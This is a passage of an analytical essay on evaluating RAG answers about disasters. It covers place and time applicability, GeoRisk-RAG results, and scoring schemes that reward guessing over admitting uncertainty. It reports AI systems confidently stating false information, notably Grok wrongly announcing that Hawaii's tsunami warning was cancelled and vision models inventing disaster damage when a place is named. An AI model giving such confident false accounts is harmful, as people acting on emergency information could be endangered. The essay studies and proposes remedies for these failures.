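Annotators agreed about as well on locations as on hazards after correction for chance. Some disagreements about hazards arose because an answer discussed several, and annotators differed over whether to count only the one in the question. Agreement on timelines was poor. Chance agreement there was 35%, which means that annotators used all three labels fairly evenly, each between about 23% and 43% of the time, so no label was common enough to be a safe default.

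Annotators agreed even less about overall relevance, which they rated from 1 to 10. The rank correlation was 0.22 between two annotators and 0.33 between annotators and GPT-4o. Shomee and colleagues take results like this as a sign that their automatic scores can reasonably stand in for human ratings. The results could equally mean that the human ratings were too inconsistent to test the scores against.

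The question about Richland shows why the annotators and the judging agents disagreed about timelines. The answer said that climate change could make the problem worse over the next 30 to 50 years. The annotators chose "yes" because the answer mentioned a timeline, GPT-4o's agent chose "n/a" because it rated the wording too vague, and the Qwen agent chose "no" because the abstracts didn't contain that range.

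Qwen was right under the written instructions, which reserve "yes" for timelines that an abstract supports. But the range of 30 to 50 years came from the specialist's user profile, so the model was partly repeating how far ahead the user wanted to plan, which no research paper could confirm or refute. The phrase needs support and should get "no" if it is a prediction about ice storms, but "n/a" is more sensible if it is only the user's planning period.

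This suggests that the main problem is a badly defined category rather than the difficulty of judging timing. The annotators' instructions list "2018", "in past decade" and "5–10 years" as examples of timelines. These could be the date of an event, the period of a trend and a planning period, which each need different evidence. An answer may contain all three, some supported and some not, but the annotator has to choose one label for them all.

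Some of the difficulty would probably remain even with a better definition. Two careful people could disagree on whether an abstract about "mid-century" conditions supports a claim about the next 30 years. Hameed and colleagues gave their annotators guidelines with worked examples, but agreement still varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.81 for affected places and 0.61 for kinds of impact.

A developer could divide the judgement into steps to find out how much of the problem comes from the definition. Annotators would first mark each time expression, then label it as a deadline, the date of an event, a trend or a planning period, and finally check it against the source. Hasbini and colleagues' database already separates start from end, and year from month and day, and leaves blank anything the report omits. If annotators agreed on the first two steps but not on the last, timing itself would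 be hard to judge. The last step should be easy for the Ashford deadline, because passage 1 gives 18:00 and annotators would only need to check whether the answer matches.

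## Applicability: a supported detail about the wrong place or time

A detail is applicable if it holds for the place and time the question is about. Checking an answer's deadline against its source is easy, but it only helps if the source is about the right town. Answer D's details are not applicable because they come from passage 2, which is about Marlow, and are false for someone in Ashford. Any checker that overlooked the difference in town gave D full marks for faithfulness and specificity.

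Answer D doesn't name a town, so a reader assumes it refers to the town in the question and reads it as "In Ashford, residents of Zone D must leave by 21:00 today." Passage 2 supports that sentence only for Marlow. A checker can account for this by adding the question's place and date to every claim before comparing it with the retrieved text. D's three claims then become claims about Ashford, which neither passage supports, so its faithfulness drops from 3/3 to 0/3. The other answers keep their scores because their details either come from a passage about Ashford or contradict one.

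### Planting rules in Oregon

*GeoRisk-RAG* (Ravi, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of details that don't transfer from one city to another. It reports that Ashland, Oregon, bars residents from planting highly flammable trees or shrubs less than 30 feet from a building, and that Bend, in the same state, has no such rule. An Ashland homeowner who received Bend's rules could plant something illegal, even though a city document supported every claim in the answer.

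The only source they cite for this contrast is an Ashland page, which supports the first half. According to the City of Ashland's *Prohibited Flammable Plants*, the city has restricted new plantings of listed species since 18 October 2018, and the 30-foot distance is also measured from buildings on neighbouring lots. The fire department can approve dwarf or low-growing varieties, but only more than 5 feet from a structure. The city's *AMC Chapter 9.04* also requires owners to remove seedlings of listed plants as often as necessary to prevent a greater fire hazard.

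The second half is true only in a narrow sense. The City of Bend's code on flammable vegetation has no list of banned species and no 30-foot limit on planting. But it requires owners of lots up to half an acre to remove all flammable vegetation, including weeds, grass, vines and brush. Owners of larger lots must maintain a 20-foot fuel break along the boundary and around structures. The maximum penalty is $750 per day for each lot, according to the City of Bend's *Flammable Vegetation* page. Ashland bans pampas grass by name. Someone with a small garden in Bend who took "no such rule" as permission to plant it might soon have to cut it down.

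A neighbouring town's rules aren't a safe substitute either. Sisters is in the same county as Bend, but *Chapter 3.7* of the Sisters development code bans listed species within 30 feet of new buildings and increases the distance on steep lots. A homeowner planting around a new house in Sisters would learn more about the local rule from the code of Ashland, in another part of the state, than from Bend's.

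Bend's code also shows how a passage can be separated from the name of the place it applies to. The opening paragraph names the city, but the clause on small lots, which begins "Any tax lot one-half acre", does not. If software splits the code into short passages, a passage containing only that clause won't identify the city. A checker that adds "in Ashland" to a claim would then find nothing in the passage to contradict it. Developers can prevent this by attaching the issuing authority and the date to every passage when indexing the documents.

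### Measuring the distance between two places

GeoRisk-RAG, the system that Ravi and colleagues built, compares places before it writes an answer. It finds the place names in the question and in each passage, and looks them up in Wikidata, a public database that records which places lie inside which others. This gives a list for each place, from the place itself up to the country. The system then finds the lowest place that both lists share and counts the steps to it:

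> distance = steps up from the question's place + steps up from the passage's place

One of their examples is the question "How do wildfire risks vary in Oregon?" The question's list is Oregon, Pacific Northwest, United States. A passage about Multnomah County has the list Multnomah County, Oregon, Pacific Northwest, United States. The lowest place on both lists is Oregon, which is 0 steps up from the question's place and 1 step up from the passage's, so the distance is 1.

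The system sorts passages by distance, uses similarity of meaning only to break ties, and keeps the first six. If the two places are the same, it answers. If one contains the other, as Oregon contains Multnomah County, it answers with a warning. If they are different places that only share a larger region, it abstains.

Suppose Ashford and Marlow are in the same county. For a question about Ashford, the method gives:

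| Passage about | Steps up from Ashford | Steps up from the passage's place | Distance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashford | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answer |
| The county | 1 | 0 | 1 | Warn |
| The state | 2 | 0 | 2 | Warn |
| Marlow | 1 | 1 | 2 | Abstain |
| The country | 3 | 0 | 3 | Warn |

With passage 1 in the collection, the system would put it first and could answer correctly. Without it, the rule would block answer D, because passage 2 is about a different town. But the sorting doesn't fully match the rule, because it ranks Marlow's order level with state guidance and above national guidance, while the rule permits an answer from either kind of guidance but not from Marlow's order. The tie-break would probably favour Marlow's order, because an evacuation order resembles the question more closely than general advice does. Ravi and colleagues don't explain how the rule treats six passages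 that call for different actions.

The hierarchy may also be too coarse for an evacuation. Wikidata is unlikely to list Ashford's zones, and when the system can't find a place, it uses the next level up. It would then treat a passage about Zone D in Ashford as an exact match for someone in Zone B.

Administrative boundaries suit laws and evacuation orders, which stop at them, but floods and smoke cross them. If Marlow is upstream of Ashford, the height of the river at Marlow may be the best evidence of what is about to reach Ashford, but the rule would exclude it.

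### Results on 449 wildfire questions

To test the system, Ravi and colleagues collected 449 questions and answers from government wildfire FAQ pages covering 19 US states. They marked 49.2% of the questions, or about 221, as location-dependent, meaning the right answer changes with the place. The systems answered from about 2,000 news articles and 125 official guidelines.

GeoRisk-RAG's four rivals were standard RAG (which retrieves by similarity of meaning), standard RAG with a reranker, a version that required the same level of place (such as any state for a question about a state), and a version that required the place name to match exactly. These are the results on location-dependent questions:

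| Method | Faithfulness | Correctness | Confident answers from unsuitable text | Appropriate warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 0.800 | 0.679 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| With a reranker | 0.773 | 0.557 | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| Same level of place | 0.750 | 0.561 | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| Keyword match | 0.909 | 0.615 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| GeoRisk-RAG | 0.965 | 0.761 | 0.009 | 0.195 |

Keyword matching beat standard RAG on faithfulness but not on correctness. This may be because a news story about a fire in the right city can match the keywords without containing the answer, so a model can repeat the story faithfully and still get the question wrong. The intervals for correctness overlap (0.552–0.683 for keyword matching and 0.615–0.742 for standard RAG), so keyword matching may not be worse. But a developer who looked only at faithfulness would have expected a clear improvement in correctness,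 which the results don't show.

The fourth column shows how often a system answered confidently although the retrieved text was about the wrong place or subject. The rate fell from 0.095 with standard RAG to 0.009 with GeoRisk-RAG, or from about 21 answers to 2. GeoRisk-RAG achieved this mostly by adding warnings rather than by refusing more often, since it wrongly declined to answer 3.0% of the time, against 3.6% for standard RAG. When someone asked about progress in early wildfire detection in Albuquerque, none of the documents covered the city. The four other systems abstained, while GeoRisk-RAG answered from text about New Mexico and warned that the information was for the whole state.

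Ravi and colleagues didn't test standard retrieval with the same warning rule, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from finding better passages and how much from warning about poor ones. Geography also doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because confident answers from unsuitable text fell from 0.127 to 0.013 on the other 228 questions, whose answers shouldn't depend on place. GeoRisk-RAG gave warnings that counted as appropriate on 31.6% of these questions, more than on the location-dependent ones. Some of these warnings may have been about thin evidence, but any about place would have distracted readers.

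One LLM judge, Nemotron-3-Super, supplied all these labels, including whether a warning was appropriate. It was given the question's location separately, which should have helped it detect mismatches, but the paper reports no check of its labels against people's. Two annotators did compare the five systems' answers to 50 location-dependent questions, without knowing which system wrote each answer. One preferred GeoRisk-RAG's answer 70% of the time and the other 69%. Their instructions described a strong answer as one with an appropriate warning or abstention where necessary, which favoured GeoRisk-RAG because Ravi and colleagues had designed it to give warnings.

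### Correct answers from the wrong place

The same judge also sorted the retrieved text by how its place related to the question's. If text about another place usually produced wrong answers, correctness should have been much lower when the places differed:

| Method | Correct, matching place | Correct, different place |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 0.683 | 0.686 |
| With a reranker | 0.718 | 0.732 |
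| Same level of place | 0.747 | 1.000 |
| Keyword match | 0.745 | 0.700 |
| GeoRisk-RAG | 0.811 | 0.685 |

Only GeoRisk-RAG did clearly worse with text from a different place; the place made little difference for standard RAG, the reranker and keyword matching. The version that matched the level of place had a perfect score, but that score probably covers only a few answers. The paper doesn't give the counts.

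Much wildfire advice, such as closing the windows against smoke, is the same everywhere, but the breakdown doesn't separate location-dependent questions from the rest. A single verdict on a whole answer can also miss one misapplied detail, as earlier tests of overall scores found. For example, an answer about gardens in Bend that drew on Ashland's pages could match the reference on pruning and dead leaves and get only the 30-foot rule wrong.

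These figures are still evidence against abstaining whenever the places differ. With standard RAG, that rule would have withheld answers that were correct 69% of the time, the same rate as the answers it let through. Abstaining makes more sense for details that one authority sets for one area, such as legal limits, evacuation zones and deadlines. For general safety advice, a system could use the text and name the place it came from.

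### Place names and remembered disasters

A detail about the wrong place or time can also come from a model's training, and naming a place can prompt the model to use it. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this on 27 models that can interpret images, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, using 240 pairs of images from 43 disasters. Each pair showed the same area before the disaster, with every building intact, and afterwards, with damaged buildings.

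The models always had to judge whether the image showed buildings damaged or destroyed by a disaster. The prompts differed only in a sentence before the question, which named a place without mentioning any disaster. The control places had no well-known disasters.

| Place named | Damage reported in intact images (false alarms) | Damage reported in damaged images (detection) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
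| The disaster's place | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A control place | 2.5% | 54.5% |

False alarms were five times as common when the disaster's place was named as when a control place was named, and detection was 18.2 percentage points higher. Compared with naming no place, naming the disaster's place raised false alarms by 5.2 points and detection by 4.2, so the models became more likely to report damage whether or not the image showed any, rather than better at judging it. Naming a control place made them miss more real damage, which is a danger for a town having its first disaster.

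One of the intact images showed the port of Beirut before the explosion of August 2020. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, a model correctly reported no damage at first, but reported damage once the request named the port. The port was damaged later, so the model misapplied a true detail, as in answer D, but the detail came from its memory rather than from a retrieved passage.

Memory is the likely cause, because the effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues tested disasters from 2025 and 2026 that particular models didn't recognise. In the 14 models with public weights, the false-alarm rate was 5.9% without a sentence naming the disaster's place and date, and 3.6% with it. The rate rose to 23.7% when the same images were paired with the places and dates of famous disasters. Across all 27 models, the models reported damage in a plain grey image 9.2% of the time when given a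 disaster's place and date, and 0.8% of the time without them.

The bias also affected simulated rescue decisions. In one task, the models had a single search-and-rescue team to send to either an intact site or a damaged one. They chose the intact site 10.6 points more often when it had the disaster's place name and the damaged site had a control name than when the names were swapped. No human analyst checked these decisions, though one probably would in a real operation.

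These results complicate the remedy for answer D. A system has to know that the resident lives in Ashford to find the right order, but if Ashford had a famous flood ten years ago, naming the town might lead the model to add details of that flood from memory. Chen and colleagues didn't test RAG systems, and a model given a clear passage may rely less on memory. A faithfulness metric should catch a remembered detail, because the retrieved text doesn't support it, but it can miss a detail from Marlow's order.

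Telling the models to rely only on the image reduced the effect of naming a place and date from 14.5 points to 3.3, but it also reduced detection of real damage by 21.3 points. Leaving out the place name doesn't fully solve the problem either, because models can guess where an image was taken. Chen and colleagues showed them images of undamaged residential areas without naming the place. For images from countries without a recent major conflict, the open-weight models reported damage in 19.3% of cases when they guessed that the image came from a country with such a conflict, and in 6.9% when they didn't.

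### Details that were true earlier or later

A date alone barely changed how often the models reported damage in intact images, but it strengthened the effect of a place name. When Chen and colleagues gave both the place and date of the disaster, these false alarms rose from 12.6% to 21.6%. They then kept the place and moved the date by up to two years in either direction. Models that were good at ordering events gave no extra false alarms for dates before the disaster. For later dates, false alarms declined gradually but were still above the normal rate after 24 months. A model that has learned about a disaster could therefore still report damage in a town that has since been rebuilt.

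Warnings change much faster than buildings. On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula led to tsunami warnings around the Pacific. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), authorities issued Hawaii's warning at 14:43 local time. That evening Grok, the social network X's chatbot, told a user that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 15:23 and that Hawaii was safe. The warning stayed in force until after 22:30, when the center downgraded it to an advisory. Four minutes after the false answer, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

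Comparing the two contradictory answers would have revealed a problem but not which one to trust. The Star doesn't establish whether Grok invented the cancellation or took it from a notice about another coast or an earlier event. Users also complained of inaccurate warning information in Google's AI overviews, the summaries above its search results. Google replied that Search quickly picks up new web content and that it now had a dedicated alert feature for the tsunami.

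The claim that Hawaii's tsunami warning was no longer in force was false that afternoon but true by midnight. According to AAP FactCheck's *Tsunami images test truth after Russian earthquake* (2025), the center announced on 31 July that the threat had largely passed. If a test had compared Grok's answer with documents collected a day later, it could therefore have marked Grok's claim that Hawaii was safe as supported.

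Official messages contain what a checker needs to avoid this. One that the National Weather Service (2025) issued during the event has a number and a time of issue, and names the stretch of Alaskan coast where the warning applied. It refers people on coasts outside its area to another warning center, and promises an update within 60 minutes. If a message was issued at time i and the next update is due by time u, a system can rely on it at time t only if:

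> i ≤ t < u

After u, the system should look for a newer message or give the time of the one it has. The message remains in effect "until further notice", so its age alone doesn't make it false, but a reader who sees "as of 19:26" at 21:00 knows to check again. Ask CAL FIRE gave a six-day-old containment figure for the Ranch Fire, but it included the date, which at least gave readers a reason to doubt the figure.

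Checking the place and time can't correct a mistaken source. Novak (2026), in *Japan's False Emergency Alert for a 9.9 Earthquake Wasn't a Cyberattack*, reports that people in Japan received an official alert for a magnitude 9.9 earthquake at 12:40 on 16 October 2026. The real earthquake had a magnitude of 6.9 and was near Kamchatka, hundreds of miles away. The Japan Meteorological Agency withdrew the alert at 12:48. Until then, a chatbot that repeated the alert would have been faithful to a current official document about the right country. After that, a check for newer messages would have caught the error. Novak mentions speculation that the agency's system had applied a formula for domestic earthquakes to a distant one. If so, the original mistake was also one of applicability.

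Outside emergencies, the right answer may change on a date that the authorities announce in advance. The City of Bend (2026) adopted fire-resistant building rules for new homes that cover permit applications from 15 May 2026. In an earlier notice, the city gave 1 April as the starting date for the same rules in Sisters. A builder who applied on 20 April therefore had to follow them in Sisters but not in Bend. The contrast between Ashland and Bend may also become out of date, since Bend Source reports that Bend's councillors planned to consider restrictions on flammable plants in May 2026. Whether hunting is legal can also depend on the date. In Wilkins (2026), *Woman Calls Police on Herself*, an Alaska woman blames a misleading Google AI overview for leading her to hunt three Wilson's snipes out of season.

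None of GeoRisk-RAG's six scores checks the date of the evidence. An Ashland page from before October 2018 would be at distance 0 from a question about Ashland today, even if it lacked the 30-foot rule. Ordinary faithfulness metrics don't check the date either. A developer can test whether a particular checker compares dates by replacing the current document with an older version, keeping the question's date the same, and scoring an answer that repeats the older version. For the Ashford question, the older version could be an order from the previous day with a deadline of 20:00. If the score stays at 3/3, the checker isn't comparing dates. Repeating the test with Marlow's order would show whether it compares places.

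## When a more specific answer is the worse one

Checking places and dates catches details that belong to another town or day, but a system often has to answer when its evidence leaves a detail in doubt. It can give an exact answer that may be wrong or a vague one that is probably right. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described this choice as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In three studies, people ranked estimates of unknown quantities, and their rankings fitted a model that adds the two considerations together.

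Key-fact coverage and similar scores reward informativeness. The main objection to them has three premises:

- A narrower claim is at most as probable as any broader claim that it entails.
- A score that rewards detail therefore pushes a model to state details it does not know.
- A wrong deadline can do more harm than no deadline.

If all three hold, a developer who chooses the system that gives the most details may be choosing the most dangerous one.

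### Do scores for detail encourage guessing?

The claim about probability is true because "18:00" entails "this evening", but the difference may be tiny. For a system that has retrieved passage 1, "18:00" can be almost as probable as "this evening", so stating the hour loses almost no accuracy. The difference matters when the order gives no time or when two notices disagree.

Whether a metric rewards guessing depends on how it scores errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Key-fact coverage has the same fault, because answer A's wrong hour and answer B's missing hour both earn 0 for the deadline.

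On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and declined to answer the rest. When the prompt made clear that wrong answers carried no penalty, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, which is nearly ten extra errors for each extra correct answer. The change came from the instructions, not from training, but a developer can get a similar result just by choosing a different model. With no mention of scoring, the older o4-mini got more right than GPT-5-mini, at 20.6%, but it got 76.8% wrong.

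Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two versions disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
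| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for all four models. Newer models have replaced these and probably know more of the answers. But the incentive comes from the score, so it will remain as long as there are questions a model can't answer.

Partial credit for vaguer answers reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. With the constant used earlier, Yona and colleagues' informativeness score gives "this evening" 0.5 and the exact hour 1. A system that is 98% sure of "this evening" has an expected score of 0.49 for that answer, so it would score higher on average by naming an hour whenever it is more than 49% sure of it.

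People also tend to give more specific answers than their knowledge supports. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory adjust their precision to balance accuracy and informativeness. But Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers too precise for their own confidence, even though they could be as vague as they liked. When they had a "don't know" option, they could avoid this by not answering. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 43 people gave ranges that they were supposed to be 95% sure contained the right answer, but only 43% of the ranges did. The median person would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

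One reason, Yaniv and Foster suggest, is that a listener can tell at once whether an estimate is informative but usually learns only later whether it was accurate. This applies to chatbots too. The woman in Zone B can see immediately that an answer includes an hour, but she may not learn that the hour is wrong until the road is flooded.

### When to state a detail

Whether a wrong deadline does more harm than none depends on the reader and on the error. Let p be the chance that a detail is right, b the benefit to the reader if it is, and h the harm if it is wrong, both compared with leaving it out. The system should state the detail if:

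> p × b > (1 − p) × h
>
> which is the same as p > h / (b + h)

With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 9, p has to be above 0.9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint by Kalai's team, proposes putting this threshold in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 paper.)

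Two errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. If the deadline is 18:00 and the answer gives 20:00, the woman in Zone B may leave too late. With the reverse error, she loses two hours. If the penalty for that is only 0.5, the system needs to be just over 33% sure to give the time. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about a lift's capacity sign, where overstating the limit is the dangerous mistake.

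Suppose, as in the earlier example about faithfulness, that a system is 99% sure of the zone, 95% sure of the height and 80% sure of the hour. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 9 for each, it should state the zone and the height but not the hour. The system has a third option, which is to be vague about the hour and name a source that has it:

| What the answer gives | Chance it is right | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Expected value |
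|---|---|---|---|---|
| "By 18:00" | 0.8 | 1 | 9 | −1.0 |
| "This evening; check the official alert" | 0.98 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.41 |
| No time | – | – | – | 0 |

The vague answer is better than both guessing and saying nothing. When it is available, stating the hour has to be worth more than 0.41, instead of more than 0. This requires p to be above 0.94, so a system that is 92% sure should still refer her to the alert.

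The benefit of 0.6 depends on her being able to check. If the phone network is down, "this evening" might be worth only 0.1 to her, and its expected value would be −0.08, slightly worse than giving no time. She might also take "this evening" to mean 19:00. A system with two undated notices, one for 18:00 and one for 20:00, could avoid this by advising her to be out by 18:00 to be safe. That advice is precise and sound whichever notice is right, as long as the road is open.

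### Leaving out doubtful claims

To apply the rule, a system needs a usable estimate of p. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents an early method for turning rough confidence scores into a guarantee. A language model splits an answer into claims and scores its confidence in each, for example by writing five more answers and counting how many contain the claim. Every claim that scores below a cut-off is then deleted.

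The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses checked examples to set error rates. For each example, people find the lowest cut-off that would leave only true claims. Suppose nine checked answers have these cut-offs, in order:

> 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.85, 0.90

For an 80% guarantee, the program takes the eighth value on the list, 0.85, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The filter would keep the zone and height in the Ashford answer and remove the hour. If new questions are like the checked ones, at least 80% of the filtered answers will contain no false claim.

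Mohri and Hashimoto tested this with GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three sets. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80% when the program removed around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the share rose by about 15 points when it removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount when it removed about 10%. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the program removed his date and place of birth but kept the newspaper he wrote for.

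The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and questions about an unusual flood may not resemble the ones that were checked. Like a faithfulness score, it also covers only errors in what an answer says, so an empty answer satisfies it.

Deleting a claim can also damage the ones that remain, such as a later step in an argument that relied on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining claims also make sense together.

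### Making doubtful claims vaguer

Deleting a deadline from an answer tells the reader nothing about when it is, even though the system may have been sure that it was this evening. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) instead rewrites the claim to be less specific. The method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those that mean the same. It starts with the most common answer and adds the closest alternatives until the set covers a target share of the samples. A language model then writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it.

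Suppose 60 of 100 sampled answers give the Ashford deadline as 18:00, 25 as 19:00, 10 as 20:00 and 5 as tomorrow morning. With a target of 90%, the set would contain 18:00, 19:00 and 20:00, and the claim would be "between 18:00 and 20:00 this evening". The target is chosen using questions with checked answers, so that the claims reach the desired accuracy. Jiang and colleagues use a language model to find the closest alternatives because embeddings often failed to capture distances in space, time and number.

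They tested the method on SimpleQA and on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, using half of each set for calibration. As the claims became vaguer, accuracy rose and stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA, the small model Llama 3 8B exceeded GPT-4o's accuracy of 38.2%. The comparison isn't fair, because the small model could give vague answers and the marking did not penalise vagueness. The study gives no figure for how much information was lost, but some examples are worrying. A trained version of the rewriter reduced a birthday of 8 May 1994 first to "in the year 1994" and then, at a higher level of confidence, to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

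*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) does measure the loss. In its method, selective abstraction, the model rates its confidence in each claim of a long answer. For each doubtful claim, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. The program keeps the most specific version rated above a threshold, or drops the claim if there is none. The model then rewrites the remaining claims as prose. For the Ashford deadline, the ratings might be 0.80 for "18:00", 0.88 for "between 17:00 and 19:00" and 0.98 for "this evening". A threshold of 0.85 would select the two-hour range, and 0.9 would select "this evening".

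They measure a claim's information by how many things it rules out:

> information = 1 − log(number of things the claim fits) / log(number of things of that type)

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" has 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

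Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biographies and 76 questions on other subjects, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They averaged the share of unsupported claims over all levels of retained information. Compared with deletion, making claims vaguer reduced this average by 21% for the biographies and 13% for the other questions. The paper also prints examples:

| Question and model | Threshold | Unsupported claims | Information kept |
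|---|---|---|---|
| The Ice Bucket Challenge, Qwen3-30B | 0 | 54.7% | 100% |
| | 90 | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| | 95 | 25.8% | 49.4% |
| The 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 25.9% | 100% |
| | 90 | 13.7% | 83.3% |

Asking a model to revise its answer and make uncertain claims vaguer worked less well. When answers kept the same amount of information, the share of unsupported claims was 11 points higher for biographies and 4 points higher for the other questions. Jiang and colleagues also found that a model told to be less specific mostly replaced names with "someone" or "something".

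Averages can hide misleading changes that are visible in the printed answers. In the full answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, the campaign raised $115 million in eight weeks and another $2.8 million during the 2010s. Both cautious versions keep only the $2.8 million, so a reader would conclude that it raised about a fortieth of the full amount. In the Marburg example, the full answer has 31 cases, six of them in Europe, while the cautious version puts all 31 in Europe. Goren and colleagues found that the rewriting step generally preserves the selected content, and that people and LLM judges mostly preferred the cautious answers. But when the answer is a warning, a developer would need to check the final wording as well as the selected claims.

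The woman in Zone B still can't work out from the two-hour range whether she can leave at 18:30, even though the range is more informative than "this evening".

All three methods depend on the system's uncertainty, and the tests used models answering from memory. A RAG system that had retrieved only Marlow's order could be very confident of 21:00, because the text states it clearly. Making uncertain claims vaguer would then leave answer D unchanged.

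### How readers treat precise figures

A wrong hour does the most harm when readers believe it. Yaniv and Foster's later paper describes one of their 1995 experiments, in which people saw two estimates, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. The experimenters told them the answer was 159 and asked which estimate was better. About 90% chose 140 to 150, although only the wider range contained the answer.

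This shows that people value precision enough to forgive a near miss. It doesn't show that they believe a precise wrong figure more than a vague one, because they already knew the truth when they chose. They also had nothing at stake, whereas a near miss can be disastrous for someone deciding when to leave. But the result is a reason to be careful with human ratings of LLM answers. If raters forgive small errors in exact answers, developers who train models on those ratings will encourage guessing, even if the raters can see the right answer.

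Yaniv and Foster argue that listeners infer from an estimate's precision how large an error to expect. They divide the error by the width of the range, so an estimate of 140 to 150 that misses by 14 has a ratio of 1.4. When 44 students chose their own level of precision, about 80% of their estimates had a ratio below 1.5. If an answer gives a deadline as "20:00", meaning to the nearest hour, and the true deadline is 18:00, the error is two hours and the ratio is 2. Someone used to human estimates would not expect an error that large, so a precise wrong deadline probably misleads people. Only an experiment that hides the true deadline from people and records what they do could confirm this.

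*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* recommends keeping the exact estimate and explaining how firm it is, rather than expressing doubt through vagueness. For Ashford, that might be "probably 18:00, but this comes from one undated notice", which gives the reader the system's best guess and a reason to check it. Jiang and colleagues reply that readers can't tell what "likely" means, and that even "an 80% chance" could describe either how confident the model is or how often it has been right. Kalai and colleagues add that withholding a doubtful answer may be better for people who ignore such warnings. The best choice therefore depends on how many readers would remember the time but not the doubt attached to it.

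### Separate scores for missing, wrong and withheld details

The objection to rewarding detail is really an objection to scores that treat a wrong detail like a missing one. Negative points, as in HealthBench, solve that problem, but a score should also distinguish a detail that an answer silently omits from one that it openly withholds, since a reader who knows that the hour is missing can look for it. (SCORE, for example, drops both from its average.)

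The penalties should reflect what readers do. Suppose researchers gave each of five versions of the Ashford answer to 1,000 people and counted how many left after the deadline. The counts below are invented. Each version gets (30 − late leavers)/20 points, so an answer that openly withholds the hour gets 0 and one that gives the correct hour gets 1.

| How the answer treats the hour | People who leave late | Points |
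|---|---|---|
| Gives the right hour | 10 | 1 |
| "This evening; check the official alert" | 18 | 0.6 |
| States that it does not have the hour | 30 | 0 |
| Does not mention the hour | 50 | −1 |
| Gives an hour that is too late | 210 | −9 |

If the same points apply to the zone and the height, answer C scores 3, answer B −3, answer A −7 and answer D −27. An answer that gave the right zone and height but only "this evening; check the official alert" for the time would score 2.6, just below C. A scores below B only if the penalty for a wrong detail is more than 5, so a developer needs data on the harm to tell which is worse.

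The scheme could also teach a system to withhold too much. Passage 1 contains the deadline, so a system that has retrieved it has no good reason to send the reader elsewhere. A developer could give −1 for withholding a detail that the retrieved text contains for the right place and time. Guessing would then score better on average than withholding at any confidence above 0.8, instead of 0.9. This should do little harm, because a system with the right passage should be well above 0.9 anyway. Applying the same penalty when the text lacks the detail would encourage the guesses that the scheme is meant to prevent.

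A developer can also state the penalties in the prompt. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested withheld more answers as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below 0, so each would have done better by never answering. Withholding answers that changed on a second attempt improved the scores at every penalty. The models evidently took the rule into account but were overconfident in their answers.

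Setting the real penalties would take two kinds of data. The first would come from a trial like the invented one. Nobody could ethically give people false deadlines in a real flood, so researchers would have to use evacuation drills, where people may behave differently, or study past alerts that contained errors. They would need to count needless journeys as well as late departures, separately for deadlines that were too early and too late.

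The second is a record of how often the system is right at each confidence level, kept separately for zones, deadlines and water levels. If about 90% of its deadlines at one confidence level are right, a developer would need to check roughly 225 of them to estimate that rate to within 4 percentage points. That is barely precise enough to distinguish a system that should state the hour from one that should send the reader to the official alert.
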